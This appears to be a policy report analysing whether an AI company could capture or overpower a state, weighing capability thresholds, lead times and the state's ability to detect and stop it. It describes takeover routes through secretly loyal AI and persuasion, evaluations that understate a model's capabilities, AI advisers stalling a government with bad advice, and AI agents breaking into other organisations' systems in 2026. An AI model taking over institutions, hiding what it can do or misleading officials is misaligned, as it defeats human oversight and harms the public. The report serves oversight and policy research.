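Before the company was ready, Russia could increase its arsenal, sabotage the company's training runs or steal its model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think AI companies cannot currently prevent a capable state from stealing their models. Pimpale warns that these measures work only if the state takes them early, because once the lead is large enough, the leader already has the AI it needs.

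### Immunity, capture and defeat

A nuclear arsenal does almost nothing to prevent a company from gaining immunity in its home country. Abroad, the company may already have limited immunity without a large lead, because a foreign government can't send police to its headquarters and would not risk nuclear war over an unpaid fine. Winter-Levy calls nuclear disputes a "balance of nerves", in which the side that cares more has an advantage. Russia could make a credible nuclear threat to protect its territory or its government, but hardly to enforce a court order against an American firm.

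Nuclear weapons offer little direct protection against capture in either country. A foreign government that discovered its ministries were serving a company would have no missile attack to retaliate against, and might not be certain who was responsible. Fearon is more worried about AI-driven "mass subversion" than about war between great powers. But states have a very mixed record of coercing nuclear-armed opponents through sanctions, cyber operations and propaganda. Russia would also be unlikely to run its ministries on American models if it had an alternative.

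The capture of a nuclear state could be very hard for outsiders to reverse. French troops could restore Gabon's president in 1964 because the plotters could not threaten France. A company that captured the US government would inherit its second-strike capability, as long as officers still accepted Washington's orders as legitimate. No foreign army could then safely restore the old government.

Home and foreign states differ most in how hard they would be to defeat militarily. At home, the company would have to beat the conventional forces, with a small risk that a desperate government would use a nuclear weapon. Abroad, it would have to prevent nearly all retaliation and keep its own government from interfering. A company that wanted to defeat a foreign nuclear power would therefore probably have to capture its home state first. The conflict would then be between two states, and the debate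 about AI and deterrence would fully apply.

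## Where the threshold might lie

Whether an AI company could overpower a state depends on what its models can do, as well as on how long its lead lasts. OpenAI's GPT-4 led every other model for about a year, longer than any model since. That lead brought OpenAI customers but no power over the US government, because GPT-4 could not do a day's work without supervision, let alone plan a coup.

Suppose instead that every developer and every large government has the same vastly superhuman AI and a similar number of chips. A company could then overpower an opponent without such AI, but not the state, which could use its own copies to uncover the company's plans, protect its own networks and design weapons.

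A company would have to cross two thresholds. The absolute threshold is how capable its AI must be to replace the soldiers, officials, engineers and allies the company lacks. The relative threshold is how far ahead this AI must be of the best AI the state can use against the company. Kokotajlo's guess of 0.3 to 3 years applies only to the relative threshold and assumes that AI has already sped up progress many times over.

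How capable a company's AI must be and how much of a lead it needs both depend on what the company is trying to do. A company trying to capture a government through secretly loyal AI needs models good enough for ministries and armies to rely on, and a lead over the people and tools that inspect those models. A company trying to defeat an army needs AI that can run factories and weapons, and a lead that lasts until the factories have produced the weapons it needs.

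*Will there be an AI hegemon* treats the relative threshold as a matter of speed. A would-be hegemon reaches "escape velocity" when it gains power faster than everyone else can organise against it. A hegemon would be much less likely to emerge from a ten-year transition to superintelligence than from a quick one, even if both ended with equally capable AI.

### An opponent one level behind

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that there is a level of AI that gives its owner power over everyone with weaker AI, even a rival only one level behind, though people who expect somebody to win the AI race often imagine one. They think the winner might have to be far ahead, as in their example of level 30 against level 15.

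If progress is gradual, as this continuity objection assumes, the state will have AI only slightly worse than the company's by the time the company builds superhuman AI. So the common argument that superhuman AI would probably beat today's armed forces doesn't show that the first company to build it could beat the armed forces of that time.

The number of weapons would also matter. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied how earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity affected military power. Ding and Dafoe think it unlikely that anyone will quickly turn AI advances into military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. A company with slightly better drones than the state but a thousandth as many would lose.

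Getting many levels ahead may also be difficult. Advancing the frontier takes more resources than catching up if returns to extra compute and data are diminishing, and followers can learn from the leader's models. Abiri points out that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, compared with $9.3 billion in China. Chinese models have nevertheless stayed within months of American ones. This is good evidence that money and chips do not secure a long lead while people do most of the research, but much weaker evidence about a company whose AI does the research.

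One reply to the continuity objection is that a company could skip many levels if its progress became fast enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each level normally takes two months and that the leading company is one level ahead of its rival. When the leader reaches level 15, its AI takes over all its research and its progress becomes nine times as fast. The rival reaches level 15 two months later, when the leader is already at level 24. If the leader had started a little over three months ahead, it would have been at level 30 when the rival reached level 15.

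Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant, for the sake of argument, that such an explosion is likely, but argue that a decisive advantage requires somebody to remain in control of the AI, and that very rapid, less cautious development makes a loss of control more likely. This is a good reason for a government not to race, but it is less reassuring to a government worried about a company, because AI that has escaped the company's control might overpower the state too.

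A better answer is that factories would not become nine times as fast in the same two months, so the leader might be nine levels ahead in AI and still have far fewer drones than the state. The reply to the continuity objection is therefore much stronger for capture, which may require hardly any weapons, than for military defeat.

A follower could also skip levels by stealing the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a scale of five security levels, with the highest able to withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and are very unlikely to reach four or five within a few months. The company's own government might not have to steal the model, since it could demand a copy if it knew the model existed and could still enforce the demand.

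In a pitch deck reported by TechCrunch and quoted by Amadori and colleagues, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up" in later cycles. By October 2026 the leading companies were still overtaking one another every few weeks or months. The later cycles have barely begun, so the prediction could still come true, but there is no sign yet of the widening gap it implies.

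### Published conditions for a decisive lead

Katzke and Futerman list three conditions that must hold for superintelligence to give a state a decisive military advantage. Military capability would have to improve extremely rapidly or discontinuously, because otherwise other states could develop their own AI and keep up. Other states would have to fail to recognise early on where the project is heading, or they could stop it. And the AI would have to undermine existing deterrents, above all nuclear ones. Katzke and Futerman take these conditions from the case for racing, without claiming that they will hold, and argue that a race would be extremely dangerous if they did.

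Superintelligence serves as the example because it is the clearest case. With AGI, a state might gain an advantage from using the technology throughout its economy rather than from developing it first. If AI spread gradually, as industrial technology did, the leading developer would not necessarily gain a decisive advantage.

These conditions are about rival states and change when the leader is a company facing its own government. The nuclear condition mostly no longer applies, since the government could hardly use its arsenal at home. The condition about interference becomes much harder to meet, because the US government could start with a court order, while China might need sabotage or missiles to stop an American project.

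A very rapid improvement in a company's AI could help the company until the government understood what was happening, then hurt the company afterwards. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, a 2026 article, predicts that policymakers without concrete evidence will probably dismiss a decisive advantage as science fiction. But it also suggests that states might risk nuclear war to prevent a rival from gaining one, especially if the rival's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion. If states would take that risk against a nuclear-armed rival, a government would presumably accept the much smaller risk of raiding a company at home.

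*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines a decisive strategic advantage as the ability to get one's way "across all levers of power" indefinitely. A company that only wanted immunity would need much less. It could lose every election, trade dispute and argument with a foreign government, as long as its own government could not enforce decisions against it.

None of these conditions specifies how capable the AI would have to be. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list this among about 400 questions that they want researchers to answer. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit organisation that favours an international halt to frontier AI development. They consider a race for a decisive advantage unacceptably dangerous, but examine it because some decision makers take it seriously. Their questions about how a US government project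 might gain such an advantage include:

- What level of intelligence would it need, and how quickly could it get there?
- Which weapons and capabilities would be decisive? Would it be enough to destroy the other side's nuclear weapons and AI?
- Would cyberattacks be enough?
- Could disinformation and superhuman persuasion be enough without any attack?
- Could other countries still retaliate?

The question about persuasion matters most for a company. If persuasion were enough, the company could cross the absolute threshold without any factories, and the size of the state's army would hardly matter.

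Barnett and Scher also ask whether a project could aim for one specific strategic capability instead of superintelligence, since a less intelligent AI would be less likely to escape control. If this is possible, the absolute threshold is not a single point on a scale of general capability. A company whose models are average overall might cross it through one exceptional capability, and an index that averages many tests could miss this.

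### Whether the decisive technology is already known

Pimpale offers two heuristics for how someone might gain a decisive advantage. The first is that early superintelligence will reach known technologies before unknown ones, because the known ones are easier. He thinks the first dangerous technologies will be ones that people would otherwise expect within 20 to 50 years. The second is that anyone willing to use a decisive advantage will take the first viable one, because a competitor might catch up while they wait for a better one. He concludes that the decisive technology will probably be one that people can already foresee. His candidates include drone swarms, cyberweapons, social engineering and the capture of industry, though he allows for "unknown unknowns".

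Pimpale supports the first heuristic with H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914), which described atomic bombs about 30 years before anyone built one. Wells knew that radium releases enormous amounts of energy as it decays, and realised that releasing such energy much faster would make a devastating weapon.

One successful prediction, chosen in hindsight, doesn't prove much. Wells also imagined something like the tank in 1903, but in 1901 he wrote that he could not picture a submarine doing anything except suffocating its crew and sinking. In 1914, German submarines were sinking British warships. The submarine still fits Pimpale's heuristic, because people knew about it long before it became important. The Dreadnought fits too, because the Italian engineer Vittorio Cuniberti published a proposal for a similar battleship three years before Britain launched it.

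Predicting how much a known technology will matter is harder. The American army had trained for years with the weapons it used in the Gulf War, yet even the best forecast greatly overestimated the coalition's casualties. The first heuristic is therefore a reasonable guide to which technologies a government should watch, but not to which will be decisive.

Suppose AI makes military research ten times as fast, and the decisive technology would otherwise take 20 years to develop. The leading company would have a working design after two years, and a rival that started four months later with the same speedup would have one four months after that. The company would have to build and use the technology within those four months. To have the design before the rival even started, it would need to do research 60 times as fast. With a tenfold speedup, a short lead is therefore more useful for software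 and persuasion than for anything that requires new factories.

The heuristic also depends on how suddenly AI improves. Pimpale expects the transition from human-level to strongly superhuman AI to take months or years if today's methods continue. If it took hours or weeks instead, he thinks the leader could gain technologies that were otherwise decades or centuries away. So the continuity objection and the first heuristic become weaker as the leader skips more levels, and a government would have less idea what to watch for.

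The American nuclear monopoly seems to contradict the second heuristic, because the United States did not use the best opportunity anyone has had. Pimpale can reply that the United States lacked the political will that his definition of a decisive advantage requires. That reply saves the heuristic but makes it less informative, since it then applies only to people already willing to act.

Even somebody willing to act might do better to wait. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company's plan has a 40% chance of success today. Each month of preparation would add 10 percentage points, but each month also brings a 15% chance that a rival catches up and ruins the plan. Waiting two months would raise the overall chance of success to 0.85² × 60%, or about 43%. If the monthly risk were 25%, waiting even one month would reduce the chance to 0.75 × 50%, or 37.5%. The second heuristic is therefore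 more plausible for a company in a close race than for one with a comfortable lead.

### Four levels of AI

The table applies these arguments to a conflict between an American company and the US government. None of the sources divides the question this way, so the table is this report's interpretation of them. The fourth column gives the premise of the sceptical argument that fails first as AI reaches each new level.

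| The company's AI | Which grade looks possible | Lead the company would also need | Premise that fails first | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI of late 2026 | None | No realistic lead would be enough | None | High |
| AI that can automate AI research | None immediately, perhaps capture later | A few months, if it lasts through the acceleration | Nobody can prepare in secret | Moderate |
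| AI better than top experts, in millions of copies | Capture, and immunity if the state depends on the company | Large enough that no other AI could protect the state | The state would act | Low |
| Vastly superhuman AI | Capture and immunity, then military defeat | Many levels, or sole possession | The state's greater force protects it | Fairly high for capture, low for military defeat |

The judgement about late 2026 is the safest because it does not depend on knowing precisely what AI can do. Even if the best models were much better than their test results, the state could still arrest the company's executives and cut off its electricity. The judgement would be wrong only if a company had a secret model years ahead of the best public ones, and the known delays between internal use and release have been weeks or months.

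AI that could automate AI research would not immediately make a company powerful, since the AI's other abilities might lag behind. The premise about secrecy would fail first, but only for research and planning. The company might reach the next level within months.

The state might not have this AI itself. In a three-hour workshop described in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, six professional forecasters and five experts estimated the chance that a project led by the US government would build and acquire the first AI that makes AI research ten times as fast. Their central forecast was 34%, with a 90% confidence interval of 11% to 61%.

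At the next level, a company would have millions of AI planners, lawyers, hackers and engineers, each better than the best human expert. The state would need comparable AI to protect itself. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra compares this to the way police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Auditors, for example, might need AI to notice fraud committed with AI. If only one company's AI were good enough for this work, the government might understand the threat and still not dare to act.

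The relative threshold matters most at this level, because a second company with equally good AI would make both capture and immunity unlikely. Another safeguard is central government control of AI projects, which Barnett and Scher think may be crucial for preserving the state's monopoly on violence. Whoever ran the government's project would then pose the danger instead of a company.

Any estimate of this level is uncertain because informed people disagree and there is no close precedent. Amadori and colleagues describe a "replacement doctrine", whose adherents expect AI to do much or even nearly all of the work people do now, but not to produce military technology that lets one actor prevail over all the others. If they are right, a company with millions of expert copies might become extremely rich without becoming a military threat. However, their view is mainly about military dominance,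 and a company could capture a government without new weapons.

A company could probably capture a state if it alone had vastly superhuman AI and kept control of it. Small groups of ordinary people have captured governments by intimidating, deceiving and persuading the right officials, and this AI would by definition be far better at all three than any person. It could also plan for the loss of a data centre or the arrest of an executive. The state's soldiers would offer little protection if they followed orders from officials who served the company.

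This argument rests on a definition, not on experience. Perhaps no amount of skill could persuade enough judges and officers in a united democracy to obey a company. Whether a company could defeat a state militarily is even harder to assess, because that also depends on how quickly the company's factories could make enough machines.

On this reading, a company would most likely become able to capture a state somewhere in the third level, and to defeat one militarily only in the fourth. It would need a large lead in capability, but that might mean being only a few months ahead if its own AI had produced most of the progress.

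### What forecasters have been asked

There seems to be no expert survey on how large a lead would be decisive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* includes forecasts of AI's effect on society, the arrival of AGI and progress on METR's time horizons. These forecasts may help predict when companies will reach each level of AI, but not what they could do to a state with it.

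The closest numerical forecast comes from *Five years after AGI, will an AI company be a military power* (will_aldred, 2024), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. In late 2025, the 59 forecasters together gave this a 6% chance. An earlier forecast, when 55 people had taken part, was 10%, with a range of 5% to 26%. Metaculus also showed a 6% chance that a single AI company would dominate the world economy five years after AGI.

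These numbers are not estimates of the threshold, because a company could capture a government without becoming a military power itself, or have a formidable private force and still obey the courts. The forecasts also combine what a company could do with what it would want to do and what a government would allow. Someone who thought there was a 30% chance that a company would be capable of becoming a military power, and a 20% chance that a capable company would try and succeed, would also answer 6%.

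## Whether a company could cross the threshold before the state acts

A company on course to overpower a state would still fail if the state stopped it before it was ready. Whether the state acts in time depends on three periods. Build time runs from the start of the company's preparations until it could overpower the state. Detection delay runs from the same start until the state understands what is happening. Response time runs from then until the state stops the company. If build time is shorter than detection delay and response time combined, there is a dangerous window in which the company could overpower the state and the state has not yet stopped it.

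### Two cases in months

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company needs 24 months to cross the threshold, and that the state takes six months to understand the plan and another six to act. The state stops the company in month 12, halfway through. Now suppose that the company needs six months, and that the state takes five months to understand the plan and another four to act. The state understands the plan a month before the company is ready but doesn't act until month nine, three months after the company crosses the threshold. The state could close that gap by understanding the plan three months earlier or by acting three months faster.

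AI progress mainly shortens build time, and it speeds up research far more than construction. The table shows what would happen to a 24-month plan if AI made research nine times as fast and the state still needed 12 months to detect and stop the company.

| What the plan consists of | Build time at the old pace | Build time with faster research | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research and planning only | 24 months | about 2.7 months | A window of more than nine months |
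| Half research, half factory construction | 24 months | about 13.3 months | The state acts first, by about six weeks |

A company is therefore more likely to have a chance to cross the threshold before the state acts if it plans to capture the government with software and persuasion than if its plan needs a large force of robots or drones.

Detection delay and response time depend mostly on institutions: who has to report to whom, how many inspectors the government employs, and who may order a company to stop. A government could use AI to shorten both, and a company could use it to lengthen them. 80,000 Hours imagines a company whose AI systems advise a government council on AI. The president sees a danger in time and proposes to block the company's merger with a rival, but the proposal stalls after the systems give bad advice, producing economic models that predict collapse.

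### Why the state might notice too late

Companies have new models for weeks or months before releasing them, so a government that judges a developer by its products is judging it by older models. Davidson and colleagues expect companies to keep the abilities most useful for a coup, such as strategic planning, persuasion and hacking, from the public for much longer. Anthropic has already done something like this. Fortune (2026) reported in June that it was still limiting its Mythos model to trusted partners such as big technology companies and banks, though it had just added 150 organisations.

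The internal versions may also be more willing to help. Davidson and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that it trains research-only models to answer even unsafe requests, without the additional safety training its released models receive. A company could restrict its employees' use of these models, but a chief executive might demand unmonitored access.

Automation would also reduce the number of people who could warn the government. Suppose each person who knows about a plan has an independent 1% chance of reporting it each month. If 100 people know, the chance that the plan stays secret for six months is about 0.2%. If only five people know, the chance is 74% over six months and 30% over two years. Building faster would therefore also help the company by leaving less time for somebody to talk. Five people might be more likely to keep the secret than these figures suggest, since the executives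 would choose people they trusted.

Test results may understate what a model can do, either by accident or because somebody wants them to. This can happen by accident when a tester limits how much computation the model can use while answering. According to Davidson and colleagues, OpenAI's o1 went from about 20% to about 80% on a mathematics competition when it could use more computation. A government tester with a small budget might honestly report that a model is much less capable than it is when the company uses it.

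### Why the state might notice in time

The company's chips, power supply, staff and factories are hard to hide, so a government would know where to look even if it didn't know the plan. A company that moved a large share of its chips to a secret project would also have fewer left to serve its customers, and would have to explain the shortfall to investors.

Slow institutions can even protect the state. If a company wants to control ministries or weapons through secretly loyal AI, the government first has to buy that AI, test it and put it to use. If an army takes two years to adopt a new system, the company needs at least two years to gain control this way, however fast its research is. The state loses this protection if it rushes adoption, and Davidson and colleagues expect military competition to create strong pressure to do so.

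Rival developers could also raise the alarm, since they know the technology and would benefit if the government restrained the leader. This would work best if several companies stayed close in capability.

Foreign intelligence services might learn of a model before the company's own government does. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, thinks it is entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing the files of American models. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, he points out that this would in a sense give it more extensive access to frontier models than the US government has. A foreign government would have little reason to warn Washington, but its reaction might alert US officials anyway.

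### What governments could learn by the end of 2026

In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues noted that developers had no duty to disclose publicly what their internal models could do. Governments have since gained several sources of information, but most depend on the companies' cooperation or concern models close to release.

| Source of information | Does it cover unreleased models? | Is it binding? |
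| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute | Yes, shortly before release | No |
| US government tests under the June 2026 order | Yes, for up to 30 days before the company shares the model with partners | No |
| EU AI Act | Mostly not, apart from some notices about training | Yes |
| California's frontier AI law | Yes, through summaries of the risks of internal use | Yes |
| New York's and Illinois' laws | Partly, through reports of incidents | Yes, New York's from January 2027 |
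| Evaluators embedded in Anthropic and OpenAI | Yes, if the companies show them everything | No |
| The September 2026 White House accord | Yes, through internal controls and an outside auditor | No |

The British institute is the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. But its access depends on the US government as well as the developers. In September, news outlets reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US officials had reviewed them. In October, Britain announced that it was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was confident that the access would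 last, but said a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

The American tests began with an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that developers may give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order rules out compulsory licensing. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House completed the testing framework by early August.

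These tests would probably not reveal a secret build-up. The 30 days end when the company shares the model, so a company could use a model internally for a year and then offer it to the government for 30 days without breaking the framework. The framework also concentrates on hacking, so it could miss a model that was dangerous because it was very good at AI research or could persuade officials.

The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, is central to these tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes that government-funded research centres, which don't take money from AI companies, should check the assessments. Review by a second group of experts would take extra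 time and money, but would make it less likely that one agency's error left the whole government uninformed.

The civilian testers are weaker. The Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. It had no permanent director in November, and its officials had begun reporting informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics will influence its findings, while others hope being closer to the president will bring it more money.

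The centre has also stopped publishing its research, reportedly after the administration told it to (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). The testing framework was still secret in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The administration later declined to release key documents about the framework to a nonprofit that had sued for them (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

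Secrecy can make a test harder to cheat, and officials may know much that the public doesn't. But if a company had captured or misled the few officials who see the results, Congress, the courts and the press could not check what those officials told them against the results.

The European Union has stronger legal powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and impose fines. But these rules mainly apply to models on the European market. The duty to notify the Commission can apply before release, once a developer knows that a model it intends to sell in Europe will exceed a certain amount of training compute. A model that an American company keeps entirely to itself would mostly fall outside the rules.

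California comes closest to requiring reports on what companies do internally. Since January 2026, its law has required large frontier developers to write regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use of their models and send them to the state's emergency office. The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks without human oversight, and models that escape their developer's control. It does not list a takeover planned by the developer's own executives, so a company could comply fully without mentioning one.

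New York's law will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and Illinois has also passed a law on frontier developers. A duty to report incidents can apply to a model still in training, but officials would learn from each report what went wrong in one incident, not what the model can do.

Evaluators who work inside a company could learn much more. In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting evaluators from outside organisations, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The evaluators would need to see every model and how the company was using its chips, and be free to tell the government what they found. A company that planned a takeover could send them away, but doing so suddenly would be a strong warning sign.

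At the end of September, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December officials and the companies agreed that each company would hire an external auditor by 31 December and have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) adds that the safeguards cover the development of advanced models as well as their release.

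The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. The auditor would be most useful against AI that disobeys the company and less useful against executives whose AI obeys them, since the executives hire the auditor.

The same limitation applies to guidance that three US agencies published on 16 October about incidents in training and testing. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains that the agencies define a control incident by an AI agent's significant "uninstructed actions". They treat the actions of a model with a deliberately planted backdoor as instructed. If an AI carried out an executive's secret orders, that would therefore not count as a control incident, however dangerous the orders were. The guidance is also voluntary.

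### How long it took to disclose the incidents of 2026

Several AI agents broke into other organisations' computers in 2026, and the dates give some idea of how quickly such news travels:

- An OpenAI agent opened files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. Australia learned of it on 10 September, 84 days later.
- Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three organisations during misconfigured tests. The breaches began in April, and Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July, three to four months later.
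- OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

Hugging Face noticed quickly because it was the victim and had people who could recognise an attack. OpenAI had full access to its own agents but needed a week after the attack ended to work out that they were responsible. A government that relied on OpenAI's reports could not have found out before OpenAI did.

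These delays measure how long it took to report incidents, and a dangerous capability may be harder to notice. The victim of a break-in may find traces of it, but a model that quietly becomes much better at research harms nobody at first. A company that wanted to hide its progress would also disclose less than companies that reported on themselves. On the other hand, governments were not looking for these incidents, and an agency with inspectors inside the company might learn about a new capability within days.

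If the Australian delay were nevertheless typical, the state in the second case above would understand after 84 days instead of five months. With a response time of four months, it would then act about three weeks after the company became ready, instead of three months after.

### How long a response takes

Ordinary policymaking is slow compared with a six-month build time. The White House took about two months to turn the June order into a testing framework. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, announced a mandatory testing bill on 18 September and introduced it on 10 November. The first deadlines under the White House accord fall three months after the companies signed it.

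Governments act much faster in emergencies, and they don't always need a new law. NDTV Profit mentions that the Trump administration blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals earlier in 2026. The police can arrest an executive within hours of a judge's order. So officials would probably spend most of the response time agreeing that the danger was real and that stopping the company was worth the damage.

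Officials would struggle to agree if the evidence was technical and the company denied everything. They would need experts they trusted, and many of the best work for the developers. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), members of the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House of Representatives plan to use their contacts in industry, government and the intelligence services to work out the causes of an AI incident and inform Congress. The caucus could shorten the argument about what had happened, but it could not order a company to stop.

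Legal deadlines can also work against the state. Under Gottheimer's bill, the NSA would have 30 days to review a model, extendable by another 30. If the government didn't finish in time, the company could go ahead. This would protect companies from endless delays, but an overworked agency would approve a model by default.

### Acting on weak evidence

A state that knows its own response time can work out when it has to start responding. In the second case, the company is ready after six months and the state needs four months to act, so the state would have to begin by month two. By then the company might have done only research, which every developer does. As AI shortens build times, the state has to decide earlier and with less evidence.

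A government that acts on weak evidence will raise many false alarms if real plots are rare. Suppose one company in 100 is preparing a takeover, and a warning sign appears at 90% of the guilty companies and 5% of the innocent ones. Out of 10,000 companies, 90 guilty and 495 innocent ones would show the sign. A government that intervened every time would be wrong in about five cases out of six.

Intervening might still be right. With these numbers, and if early intervention always works, intervening makes sense when a takeover would be more than 5.5 times as bad as a mistaken intervention. Many people would say a takeover would be far worse than that. But the calculation assumes that the government knows how reliable the warning sign is. Nobody has observed an AI company attempting a takeover, so there are no past cases from which to estimate that reliability.

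Intervening by mistake could also do serious harm. Shutting down the leading developer would interrupt service to its customers, perhaps including the armed forces, and could let a foreign rival take the lead. An intervention could even cause the outcome it was meant to prevent, because a president who seized a developer's models on a vague suspicion would then control them himself.

Measures short of a raid would do less harm if the government's suspicion turned out to be wrong. It could send inspectors, demand a list of the company's largest training runs, or order a short pause while it investigated. These measures give the government more time only if it can carry them out quickly and the company obeys. A company that expects a raid at the first sign of success has a reason to hide its progress or hurry.

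*Demonstrating Restraint* deals with a similar problem between countries. Fear of American AI might lead foreign governments to take extreme preventive action against the United States, even if a decisive advantage were technically impossible. The paper therefore examines how the United States could convince them that it would not use such an advantage to threaten their survival. Two of the difficulties it identifies also apply to a company trying to reassure its own government.

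A penalty that deters somebody today may not deter them once they are far more powerful. The highest fine for a violation of California's law is $1 million, which Anthropic earned about every 15 minutes in the first half of 2026. A chief executive's intentions may also change, especially once a takeover becomes easy.

The paper suggests that reassurance is easier when the other side is uncertain, because the reassurance only has to make an attack look unnecessary. It also considers steps that would make the advantage hard or impossible to abuse. A company could do the equivalent by sharing some of its power, for example by giving the government and several independent organisations access to its best models.

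A foreign state might also sabotage the company's work before the US government noticed anything unusual. *Demonstrating Restraint* cites research showing that Chinese military researchers regarded Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power.

### Giving others access to internal models

Several proposals would give outsiders access to models that companies now keep to themselves, or at least make the companies reveal more about them.

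| Proposal | Who would gain access or information | Would it cover a model the company never releases? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ajeya Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence | Anyone willing to pay | Yes |
| Davidson and colleagues | Several independent organisations | Yes |
| Gottheimer's bill | The NSA | Apparently not |
| A revised version of the FRONTIER Act, another bill in Congress | Auditors and the public or government | Probably, if AI does the company's research |

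Cotra's rule, which would require companies to sell any model they use internally, would do the most to reduce the company's lead. Outsiders could use the model and discover what it can do, which would shorten the detection delay. The rule would also increase build time, since the company would need longer to get far enough ahead.

The drawback of Cotra's rule is that a model may be dangerous in the hands of the public. Anthropic restricted Mythos because of its hacking abilities, and the rule would have required it to sell the model to everyone or stop using it. The rule could allow exceptions for dangerous models, but these would exempt the models a company would need for a takeover, since those are also the most dangerous.

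Davidson and colleagues propose sharing the strongest capabilities with a limited number of independent organisations. That would reduce the danger to the public, but someone would have to choose the organisations, and a company could favour friendly ones. The June order has the same problem on a smaller scale, because it sets no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The Federation of American Scientists wants the government's standards institute to publish such criteria.

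Access does little good if the company can hide a better model. Cotra accepts that a third party would have to verify compliance. An inspector could check how the company uses its chips, which Davidson and colleagues want developers to disclose. If the inspector knew the total usage but could account for only half of it, the company would have to explain the rest. This check would work less well if a better method let the company train a powerful model with few chips.

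Unlike the June order, Gottheimer's bill would be binding, but it would apply only when a company was about to release a model or deploy a substantially modified one. A company that kept its best AI for its own use would seem to have nothing to submit. The revised FRONTIER Act comes closer to addressing this gap. According to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise, it would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. A small lead could grow quickly at this stage, so the government would learn of it while it might still be able to act. However, an audit would not give the state use of the AI.

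A business group, the Leadership Now Project, wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of AI models that pose catastrophic risks. This power would shorten response time, because officials would not have to look for legal authority during the crisis. It would have to cover internal use as well, since a ban on selling a model would have little effect on a company that didn't intend to sell it.

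The Congress that meets in January 2027 will probably be more willing to regulate AI. Wiblin thinks that protection for whistleblowers at AI companies, mandatory incident reports to Congress and "kill switches" might attract large majorities in both parties. Whistleblower protection could matter a lot if only a few people knew about a plan. In the calculation above, raising each person's monthly chance of speaking up from 1% to 5% would cut the chance that five people keep a secret for six months from 74% to 21%.

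But President Trump opposes binding rules and can veto them. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat voted to override a veto, they would still need the votes of about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Davidson and colleagues want safeguards in place before AI can meaningfully help with a coup, because a leader who already has that much power might be able to remove them.
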